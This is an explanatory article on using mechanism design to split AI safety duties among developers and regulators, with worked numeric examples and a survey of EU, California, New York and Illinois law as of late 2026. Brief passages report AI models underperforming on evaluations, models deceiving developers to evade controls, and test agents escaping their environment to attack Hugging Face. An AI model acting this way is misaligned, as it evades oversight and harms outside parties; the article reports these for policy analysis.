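# Mechanism design for dividing AI safety duties between developers and regulators

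## What does it mean to design a rule for self-interested developers?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people and firms who pursue their own interests and know things the rule-maker does not. Leonid Hurwicz started it in 1960, when he described an institution as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns those messages into an outcome. Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson built much of the later theory, and the three shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for this work. Tshilidzi Marwala uses the field's nickname, "reverse game theory", in United Nations University's *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance* (2026). The name fits because mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would lead self-interested players to it, while most game theory takes the rules as given and predicts how people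 will play.

Economists have used these tools on auctions, taxes and monopolies. A newer use is to divide the work of keeping AI systems safe. A safety duty is a legal or contractual obligation to assess, test, reduce, monitor, report or pay for a risk from an AI system, and four kinds of party matter most when someone hands such duties out:

- The developer trains a general-purpose AI model. It knows what data went in, which safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this it never publishes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.
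- The downstream firm adapts or deploys another firm's model for a particular use, such as a bank that puts a chatbot in front of its customers. It sees how people use the model there, but often not how the developer made it.
- The verifier is a private body that audits or certifies a developer's safety work.
- The regulator is a public body that sets duties, inspects and punishes.

The real chain is longer. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and argue that a law works better the more precisely its drafters identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. The verifier is included because governments are short of technical skill. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly, but that if industry writes the technical standards,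 private firms make value judgments that belong to accountable public bodies.

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts safety work into finding risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process. In practice, these duties include red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weak points), limits on who may use the model, audits and incident reports. Paying for harm afterwards is also a duty. Evidence that these practices reduce harm in the real world is still limited, so even a perfectly obeyed rule could improve safety less than its designers expect.

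### Why the market alone supplies too little safety

Firms have selfish reasons to care about safety. A travel agency loses customers if its chatbot gives them bad legal advice. But many AI harms fall on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. When someone uses an image model to make fake intimate pictures of a stranger, the stranger suffers most of the harm and the developer loses little money.

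Each developer also has a reason to wait for others to pay for safety research. If one works out how to stop a model from giving dangerous answers, rivals can often copy the method for much less than it cost to discover. Developers also choose between research projects by which one wins customers most cheaply. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that investment in safety research then depends on whether safety is the cheaper way to gain a market advantage.

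Some of the shortfall in safety spending appears even when harm to outsiders isn't counted. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing downstream firms. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do, then each firm bargains with it over the access fee, decides how much safety training to add and sets its output. Accidents cost the downstream firms money, while the developer gains from safety only because it can charge a higher fee for a safer model. Competition generally pushes the downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may well spend less than that amount, because bargaining gives it only part of what its safety work is worth to its customers.

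Suppose extra training would save ten client firms 1 each and cost the developer 7. The clients would gain 10 in total, enough to cover the cost, but a developer that captures half the gain through its fees collects only 5, so it skips the training. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main welfare measure excludes harm to consumers from accidents, so a fuller count would presumably find a larger gap between the private and social benefits of safety. Competition over speed, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) both model, widens that gap.

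Suppose a developer can do an extra round of testing and repair before it releases a model. The work costs the developer 3, saves it 1 in losses of its own and saves the public 5. Society gains 6 and spends 3, so the work is worth doing. Left alone, the developer won't do the work because it would end up 2 worse off, and a rule has to overcome that disincentive.

### Which fine or payment is enough?

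The developer needs a reason worth at least 2. A fine of 2 for skipping the work is just enough, and so is a payment of 2 for doing it. (At exactly 2 the developer is indifferent. Economists usually assume that it then complies; a cautious regulator would add a little.)

The two rules produce the same testing, but different people pay for it. Under the fine, the developer complies and bears the net cost of 2 itself. If its product earns a profit of only 1.5, it will withdraw the product instead. The payment keeps that developer in the market, but the money comes from taxes. If raising 1 in tax costs the economy 1.3, a payment of 2 wastes 0.6, and the net gain from the testing drops from 3 to 2.4.

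This assumes the regulator knows that testing costs the developer 3. If it wrongly believes the cost is 2, it will set the fine at 1, and the developer will pay the fine and skip the testing. If it orders testing regardless of cost, another developer may have to spend 8 on testing that is worth 6.

The regulator can avoid this difficulty by charging any developer that skips the work 5, the full harm to the public. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. A developer that faces it will do the work whenever the work costs less than 6, which is exactly when the work is worth doing, so the charge isn't excessive even though it is much larger than a fine of 2. The regulator doesn't have to ask about costs, but it does have to know the harm to the public, and for AI risks that number may be harder to find than the 3.

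### Mechanisms, types and truthful reports

A mechanism is a set of rules that assigns duties, permissions and payments based on what the parties do or report. In the example, "Any developer that completes the testing receives 2" is a mechanism. A party's type is its private information about itself, here the developer's cost of 3. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting truthfully or acting as the designer intends. It meets the participation constraint if no party would be better off staying out, leaving or withholding its product. It implements a goal if self-interested parties reach the intended outcome whatever their types.

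Now suppose the regulator asks the developer what the testing costs and pays that figure minus 1. This rule is not incentive compatible, because a developer with a cost of 3 will claim 4 and collect 3, instead of the 2 it would get by reporting honestly. Utility regulators are familiar with this problem. Conversable Economist's *The Nobel Prize to Jean Tirole* (2014) describes how a firm under a price cap can claim high costs to get a generous cap, cut its costs, keep the profits for a few years, and then claim high costs again when the cap is due for renewal.

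Could a cleverer procedure get the truth out, with tiers of licence, say, or several rounds of bargaining? Nobody can check every possible procedure one at a time. The revelation principle makes that unnecessary. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and Myerson later developed the most general one. Whatever a mechanism achieves in equilibrium (a state in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone), there is another mechanism that achieves the same thing, in which every party just reports its type and has no reason to lie. The proof, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sets out in general form, goes like this for developers whose testing costs either 3 or 4:

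1. Take any procedure, however elaborate, and suppose that each developer has found its best way to play it. The cheap developers file one set of papers and the expensive ones file another.
2. Replace the procedure with a clerk. Each developer tells the clerk its cost, and the clerk files whatever papers a developer with that cost would have filed.
3. A cheap developer that lies to the clerk gets the expensive developer's papers. But it could have filed those papers itself under the old procedure, and it chose not to, because its own papers served it at least as well.
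4. So it has no reason to lie, and everyone gets the same result as before.

No agency would employ such a clerk, but the principle is useful because it narrows the search for a rule. If no rule under which developers truthfully report their costs can achieve a goal, then no rule of any kind can.

The regulator in the earlier example now knows that testing costs some developers 3 and others 4, but not which developers have which cost. It would like to pay low-cost developers 2 and high-cost developers 3, but it can't, because the low-cost developers would all claim to have high costs. Its two sensible options are to pay everyone 3, which gives each low-cost developer 1 more than necessary, or to pay everyone 2 and accept that high-cost developers won't test.

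Suppose nine developers in ten are cheap, and taxes carry the same 30 per cent overhead. Paying 3 brings an average net gain of 0.9 × (6 − 3 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (6 − 4 − 0.9) = 2.0 per developer. Paying 2, which only the cheap developers accept, brings 0.9 × (6 − 3 − 0.6) = 2.16. So the regulator does better by knowingly leaving some worthwhile testing undone. If it could see each developer's cost, it would reach 2.27. With equal numbers of cheap and expensive developers, paying everyone 3 is better, by 1.6 to 1.2. David Baron and Myerson found the same kind of trade-off for monopolies in 1982: the regulator has to weigh the windfall it leaves the firm against the useful output it gives up. Hurwicz had already proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy no mechanism can be incentive compatible, satisfy the participation constraint and also be fully efficient.

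Incentive compatibility makes honesty an equilibrium, but a truthful mechanism may have other equilibria too. Suppose two developers know of the same flaw in their models, and the regulator can punish one's silence only if the other's report exposes it. Both will report if each expects the other to, but both can safely stay silent if each expects silence. Maskin studied when a designer can write rules under which every equilibrium is a good one.

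### Hidden action and hidden information

A regulator can be in the dark in two different ways, and the remedies differ.

Hidden action is effort that the rule-maker cannot observe. Suppose a developer reports that twenty people red-teamed its model for six weeks and found nothing serious. The regulator can see the report and perhaps the invoices, but not how hard those people looked. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard, and the usual remedy is to tie rewards or penalties to a result that depends on effort.

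Hidden information is a fact that one party knows and the rule-maker does not. For example, a developer may already know from internal tests, before any rule applies, that its new model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. This creates a problem called adverse selection. The rule has to give the developer a reason to disclose the fact, or to make a choice that reveals it, because rewarding effort does not solve this problem.

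Most real cases mix the two. The economist Roland Fryer, writing in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, listed AI developers among the parties whose true costs, motives and daily conduct a regulator often can't observe, and who behave strategically because they know it. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole had combined both problems in one equation in 1986. In their model, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains, a firm's cost is its type minus its effort, and the regulator observes only the cost. If a developer's safety programme costs 10, it may have been a job that would have cost 12 without good management, or one that cost 10 because nobody tried to save anything. Reimbursing whatever the developer spends removes any reason to economise, while a fixed sum large enough for the hardest case overpays everyone else. Laffont and Tirole's solution combines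 a lump sum with a payment that varies with the observed cost.

A rule for self-interested developers has to account for the information they can hide. Marwala, in the United Nations University article, proposes borrowing the rule by which one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. The developer discloses its model's risks and suggests how to test them, and the regulator picks the strictest of those tests, which is supposed to keep the developer honest. But the cake rule works because the chooser can see the slices. The regulator can't choose a test that would expose a risk the developer left off the list, and a developer that expects strict treatment for whatever it admits has some reason to admit less. The proposal also needs a separate way to detect and penalize omissions.

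### What the regulator can check, collect and keep

Every rule so far depends on the regulator being able to tell whether the developer did the work. Suppose inspectors catch only half of the developers that skip it. A fine of 2 then costs those developers only 1 on average, so the regulator has to double it to 4. If inspectors catch one in ten, the fine has to be 20.

Regulators may have poor odds of detecting violations by AI developers. Tests before release are poor predictors of real-world behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and experiments have found that models sometimes do worse on evaluations than elsewhere. Regulators may also have to judge a model from its outputs alone, since developers guard its internals as trade secrets. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) stress in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that any such verdict rests on a finite sample,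 so a model that fails on one sample may pass on the next. Regulators could respond by requiring things that an inspector can check, such as whether the developer ran a named test and filed the results. The developer might then do that test well and neglect everything else.

The regulator also cannot always collect the full fine. If the developer has only 10 to lose, a fine of 20 takes only 10. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected fine is 1, and the developer skips the work. Penalties for large harms are similarly weaker against judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay the full damages they owe.

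A developer can also respond to a rule by moving to a country with looser rules, keeping a product out of one market or dropping it altogether. In Tsoy's model, a safety floor (a minimum level of safety that a firm must reach) never lowers total investment in safety, whether the regulator imposes it on the developer or on the firms downstream. But a strict floor reduces profits, and a very strict one may drive the developer out of the market. Fines have a similar drawback, which subsidies avoid at taxpayers' expense. These results assume perfect enforcement, which the previous two paragraphs give little reason to expect. Some exits are desirable. Singh and colleagues define the ideal outcome as one in which providers that break the rules stay out of the market and providers that comply stay in. It is hard to keep the first group out without also losing the second.

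### The regulator is a player too

Regulators have small budgets and compete with AI companies for technical staff, but textbook examples often assume that they carry out the rule automatically. An inspection rate that works in theory may be more than the agency can afford. Regulators also work slowly, and major legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve from month to month.

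Officials also have their own aims. They may want to avoid conflict, run a larger agency or get a later job in the industry. Laffont and Tirole's work on capture, in which an agency colludes with the firm it oversees, treats this as part of the design problem, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that later models also include collusion by the firm's auditor. If a verifier's report decides whether a developer may release a model, the developer has an obvious reason to try to win over the verifier.

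Commitment is also difficult, because a threat or promise works only if the developer believes the regulator will follow through. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that governments cannot credibly promise not to bail out a critical sector after a disaster, which gives the sector less reason to be careful beforehand. A threat to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks already depend on also lacks credibility, because withdrawing it would hurt them.

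Promises about payments can fail too. The regulator that decided to pay 2 and let the expensive developers skip the testing can see at the end of the year who turned the money down. If only the expensive developers did, it will be tempted to offer them 3 the next year, because their testing is still worth doing at that price. A cheap developer that expects this does better by refusing the 2 now, passing for expensive and collecting the 3 later. The public then goes without a year of testing that the developer would have done for 2 if it had believed the offer would never improve.

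## Who carries which safety duty under the rules now in force?

The regulator in those examples could pay developers for testing, but none of the main AI safety rules provides for this. The European Union and three American states impose duties backed by fines. The state laws are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315, and only California's already applies. Six technology companies also signed voluntary promises at the White House in September 2026.

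Under all five rules, the developer makes the first assessment of its model's risks and decides when to release it. No regulator has to approve a model beforehand. The rules differ mainly in who checks the developer's work, how quickly it must report an incident and what it pays for a breach. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
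|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary |
| Who assesses the risk | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who checks the assessment | The Commission may; outside evaluators usually must under the Code of Practice | No outside check required | No outside check required | Independent auditor, every year, for compliance with the developer's framework | Internal team, then an outside auditor or evaluator |
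| Who decides on release | Developer, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No duty to report to the government |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

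### The European Union

Article 53 of the AI Act sets the basic duties for general-purpose models. A developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell downstream firms what the model can and can't do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A firm that modifies someone else's model heavily enough can become responsible for some of these duties. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

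Article 55 adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, guard the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides more. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. It must normally also use independent evaluators, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the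 harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health or property.

A developer that doesn't sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Meta chose this option in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Developers can therefore choose between a known procedure and their own method, which they may have to defend. The second option should suit a developer that has a good method and can prove it.

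Developers have reason to answer the Commission honestly mostly because it can check for itself. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or pull the model from the market. Article 101 lets it fine a developer for giving false or incomplete information in reply to a request, as well as for breaching its duties. If a developer's internal tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer leaves that result out when the Commission asks for it, the AI Office might still find the ability by running a similar test.

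The Commission has the power to evaluate models but no duty to evaluate any particular one. Its firm duties are lighter, such as keeping a public list of models with systemic risk. How much the threat of testing matters depends on whether the AI Office can hire enough people who know how to test a frontier model.

### California

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold. A developer whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has systemic-risk duties in Europe but none under SB 53. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

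Under the enacted law summarized in AGORA's *California SB 53*, a large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a transparency report for each new model. The state's Office of Emergency Services must set up channels for incident reports and risk assessments, but it doesn't have to test any models.

Developers give some private information only to the state. An earlier version of the bill would have made them publish their risk assessments of models they use internally. They now send the office confidential summaries instead, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Developers have less reason to withhold information when rivals can't read the summaries, but outsiders also can't spot what a developer left out.

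SB 53 is an unusual mechanism because what a developer tells the state it will do becomes its legal duty. Suppose developer A promises that outsiders will test every new model, and developer B promises to consider outside tests where appropriate. Both skip the tests to meet a launch date. A has broken the law and may owe $1 million, but B probably hasn't broken it. A developer therefore does better by promising less if it expects to cut corners, or if it is careful but isn't sure it can always keep its word.

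The law does limit how little a developer can promise. The framework must cover listed subjects, including how the developer sets risk thresholds and protects its models from theft. Customers and journalists can compare B's version with A's. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes an exemption for good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

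Incident reporting also has a gap. According to the committee analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of "critical safety incident" to events that cause harm. In the final text, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a company's servers without injuring anyone, that might or might not count, and the developer makes the first judgment.

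### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that she had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendments brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, which left $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's legislators had also cut their maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before they passed SB 53.

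New York's law still differs from California's in two important ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. If developers respond with vague frameworks, the office may be able to tighten the requirements without new legislation.

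From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither of the other two states requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must be competent and free of conflicts of interest. The developer must send the audit report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and keep it for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted version.

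The audit tests whether the developer complied with the law's framework requirements. This makes it harder for a developer to claim it ran a test that never took place. The audit does less about tests the developer never promised, so developers still have a reason to promise little. Several states have also considered licensing private verifiers, who would have a larger role than auditors have in Illinois.

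Illinois also relies on employees, who may know things that the state and the auditor can't see. Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, with monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern and quarterly summaries for directors. Employees can also call a state hotline. If the hotline raised the chance of catching a violation from one in ten to one in two, it would increase the expected penalty as much as making the fine five times as large.

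A developer that operates in all three states must meet the shortest deadline. If it discovers an incident on 1 March, it must tell New York and Illinois by 4 March but has until 16 March to tell California. It would gain little by telling California later. Curl and Rozenshtein observed that the California and New York laws were beginning to work as a national standard for catastrophic AI risks even before Illinois added its own.

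### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the one-page accord. They promised four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* both describe. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will repeat the check, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

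The government does not appoint auditors or prescribe tests, and the companies will meet to set their own standards. Information from engineers goes no further than the company's own board. The accord sets no penalty for a company that hides a bad audit from the public.

The promises might still have some legal force. California's consumer law forbids misleading business practices, so a company that announces an outside audit and never commissions one could face a claim under it. In June the president ordered a scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release if the developer agrees. None of the state laws comes as close to giving a public body that kind of access.

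### What does one maximum fine cost?

For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, a fine of $1 million is 0.01 per cent of revenue, or about 53 minutes of sales. The $3 million that New York and Illinois can seek for a later violation equals a little over two and a half hours of sales. The European maximum of 3 per cent is $300 million, or about eleven days of sales.

For a developer with revenue of $500 million, roughly the level at which the state laws' heavier duties begin, a $1 million state fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue. For a developer with revenue of €500 million, the European maximum is €15 million, because 3 per cent of revenue equals the Act's fixed amount at that level. As revenue grows further, the European maximum stays at 3 per cent, while the state fine becomes a smaller share. The 7 per cent ceiling that Fryer cites for the AI Act applies to uses of AI that the Act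 bans outright. Developers of general-purpose models face the 3 per cent ceiling.

Suppose that finishing a risk assessment properly would delay a launch and cost the larger developer $5 million in lost profit. A single $1 million fine wouldn't change its decision even if detection were certain, but a one-in-sixty chance of a $300 million fine would be enough. Both calculations overstate the deterrent, since a regulator will rarely impose the maximum. But a developer may break a state law several times, and it also risks its reputation and its relations with officials. The public finding of guilt that comes with a state fine probably matters more than the money.

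### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. New York and Illinois can't yet impose penalties under their own laws. The European Commission has had the power to issue fines over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and it usually takes longer than that to fine a company. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, it fined the social network X in December 2025, almost two years after opening formal proceedings.

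In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that California's SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign a risk tier for each danger. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company then made three major releases without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, says this broke the law at least three times. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It did publish assessments under an older internal framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

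If a court agreed with the watchdog and counted one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Counting each missing tier separately would raise it to $12 million, still less than half a day's sales for the developer with $10 billion in annual sales. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." OpenAI would have faced less legal risk here if its framework had promised no tiers.

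On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack that July, when AI agents the company was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). In August, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

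The suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance. Both claims rest on laws much older than SB 53, and they let the state challenge the testing itself. SB 53 penalizes developers for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow their own frameworks, so a developer whose framework allows reckless testing can do it without owing a penalty under that law. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At that rate, it would take 400 violations to match one maximum SB 53 fine. The state also wants court orders against the company and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost OpenAI far more. No court has ruled on the claims.

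The case also shows how hard it is to make honest reporting worthwhile for developers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that admission is now part of the case against it. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Other developers will have noticed that both frank answers and withheld details can end up in a complaint.

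Developers also can't report what they don't know. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and Illinois' 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe one occurred. Under both rules, a developer that watches its agents closely has to report sooner and more often than one that barely watches them. A reporting deadline therefore needs a separate duty to monitor, which is itself a hidden action.

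### Could federal law override the states?

All three state laws stood in early December 2026, and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The attempts to override the states have come from the executive branch. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already displaces some of those laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these actions is a statute. They can still have effects, as when Colorado replaced its AI law, which dealt with discrimination, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

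A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, threatens the state laws more directly. The July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November that it override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her party takes control of both chambers in January, and she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

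Industry's main argument for a single rule is that conflicting state laws are expensive to follow, especially for small firms, and may drive some services out of a state. This is a participation constraint, and it is a valid concern for AI rules in general. The argument is weaker against the heavier duties in these three laws, which exempt developers with revenue below $500 million.

Whoever applies Trahan's version would have to make a difficult comparison between state and federal law. A state law that requires reports within 72 hours but no audit might be stricter or weaker than a federal law with a longer deadline and a yearly audit. The uncertainty weakens the state laws even while they remain in force. Illinois' first audits are due in 2028, and a developer that expects Congress to cancel them has little reason to start preparing now.

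## Should the developer or the regulator look for the harms?

Current rules leave the first search for a model's dangers to its developer. That seems sensible, since the developer built the model and can often find a flaw for less money than an official who starts from nothing. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi applied similar reasoning to accident law. He proposed that courts stop asking who was at fault and put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it for the least money. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of injuries, precautions, spreading the risk and running the legal system.

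Suppose finding a dangerous flaw would cost the developer 3 and the regulator 6. The developer should search, and the regulator shouldn't repeat the search, because that would cost 6 and find nothing new.

The principle works less well when the parties don't know which of them can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the example of two barges on course to collide, where only one needs to turn. If either turns, neither owes damages, so each captain has some reason to wait for the other. A fine for failing to turn removes that reason, because a captain who doesn't turn owes it even if the barges don't collide.

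Officials can impose such a fine only if they can see which way the barge went. A developer's search for flaws is a hidden action, so checking it takes work. If the search costs the developer 3 and checking it costs the regulator 4, the total is 7, but the regulator could have done the whole search itself for 6.

The developer's true cost is also hard to work out from its budget, because people and computers that look for harms can't build the next product at the same time. OpenAI once promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, but never delivered it and later disbanded the team. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) mentions this case and builds a model around the trade-off.

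### A firm that looks before release and a regulator that looks after

The model has one firm and one regulator, and events run in this order:

1. The firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harm. The more it spends on investigation, the likelier it is to learn how harmful the product is and the less likely it is to finish the product. Anything it learns becomes public.
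2. If development succeeds, the product goes on the market. The regulator can do nothing before this point.
3. If the firm has established the harm, the regulator either bans the product or allows it and charges a fine.
4. If the firm has established nothing, the regulator can try to ban the product straight away as a precaution, or investigate first. A more thorough investigation costs more and has a better chance of an answer, up to a limit that the regulator's budget sets. If the investigation fails, the regulator allows the product or tries to ban it.

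The regulator can't fine anyone without proof of harm, and courts or politicians may block a ban that lacks proof. The firm pays the fine on a product that stays on sale, so it works more like a permit fee or compulsory spending on warning labels than an ordinary fine.

If the product stays on sale, the firm earns a profit *π* and pays a fine *L*, customers get a benefit *V*, and the product causes harm *h*. The firm's payoff is then *π* − *L*, the regulator's is *V* − *h* + *L*, and society's is *π* + *V* − *h*. The fine cancels out of society's total because it only transfers money. The regulator ignores the firm's profit, as many consumer-protection agencies do, so it is more cautious than is best for society.

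### How much should each of them look?

Suppose a product is worth 10 to society, counting both profit and customers' benefit, and is equally likely to do harm of 0 or 30. The average harm is 15, so a ban is best if nobody knows the actual harm. Learning the actual harm is worth 5 on average, because half the time it allows the sale of a harmless product worth 10. Assume the firm spends a share *p* of its resources on investigation and the rest on development, and that its chance of discovering the actual harm is *p* and its chance of finishing the product is 1 − *p*.

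If the regulator can find the harm for 1, a product that arrives without an answer is still worth 5 − 1 = 4 on average. Society's expected gain is then (1 − *p*) × (5*p* + 4(1 − *p*)), which is 4 when *p* is zero and about 3.7 when *p* is one-tenth. The firm should investigate nothing, because an early answer saves the regulator 1 but the firm risks a product worth 4 to get it.

If the regulator's search costs 6, it isn't worth doing, since the answer is worth only 5. The regulator will ban a product without an answer, so that product is worth nothing. Society's gain shrinks to (1 − *p*) × 5*p*, which reaches its maximum of 1.25 when the firm spends half its resources on investigation.

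Between these extremes both should be ready to look. The firm should start to investigate once the regulator's cost passes 2.5, and at a cost of 4 it should spend three-eighths of its resources, with the regulator stepping in whenever the firm comes up empty. That division yields about 1.56. (The fixed cost is a simplification. In the full model the regulator can begin investigating for almost nothing, so it should always do at least a little.)

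The spread of possible harms matters as well as the average. If the product did harm of 14 or 16 instead of 0 or 30, the average would still be 15, but the regulator should ban the product either way, so nobody should investigate which it is. Figueroa and colleagues also show that the regulator should look hardest when a product's value is close to its average harm, while the firm should look less hard as the value rises.

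### Why an efficient regulator discourages the firm

A legislature can't order this division of work as a planner could, because it sees neither party's effort. It has to rely on three tools: the size of fines, permission to ban without proof, and the regulator's budget. Figueroa and colleagues prove that these tools are enough to make the regulator behave efficiently, but that once it does, the firm stops investigating.

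Suppose the product's value of 10 is made up of 4 in profit and 6 in benefit to customers. The rules that make the regulator efficient then depend on the average harm. In every row below, the legislature must also cap the investigation budget at the efficient level.

| Average harm | Fine on a product that stays on sale | Ban without proof | Why the firm doesn't investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 6) | Any amount up to the firm's profit | Makes no difference | It can sell the product without an answer |
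| Moderate (6 to 10) | At least the harm minus 6, when the harm is between 6 and 10 | Forbidden | It can sell the product without an answer |
| Large (above 10) | The whole profit | Permitted | The fine leaves it no profit even with an answer |

Suppose the chance of harm is only one in ten, so that the average harm is 3. If the regulator knows nothing more, it allows the product and the firm earns 4. If the firm investigates and gets an answer, it faces a one-in-ten chance of a ban, which lowers its expected profit to 3.6 before any fine, so it is better off not knowing. The regulator is too keen to look. Finding and banning a harmful product saves society 20 (the harm of 30 less the value of 10), but the regulator ignores the lost profit and counts 24. On average, an answer is therefore worth 2 to society and 2.4 to the regulator, before counting fines. The budget needs a cap because the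 regulator would otherwise pay 2.2 for a search, which is more than the answer is worth to society.

With moderate harm, say a one-in-four chance of 30, the expected harm is 7.5. Society should still allow the product, but a regulator that counts only the customers' benefit of 6 would ban it. The legislature therefore has to forbid bans without proof of harm, and the firm can again sell without finding out whether the product is harmful.

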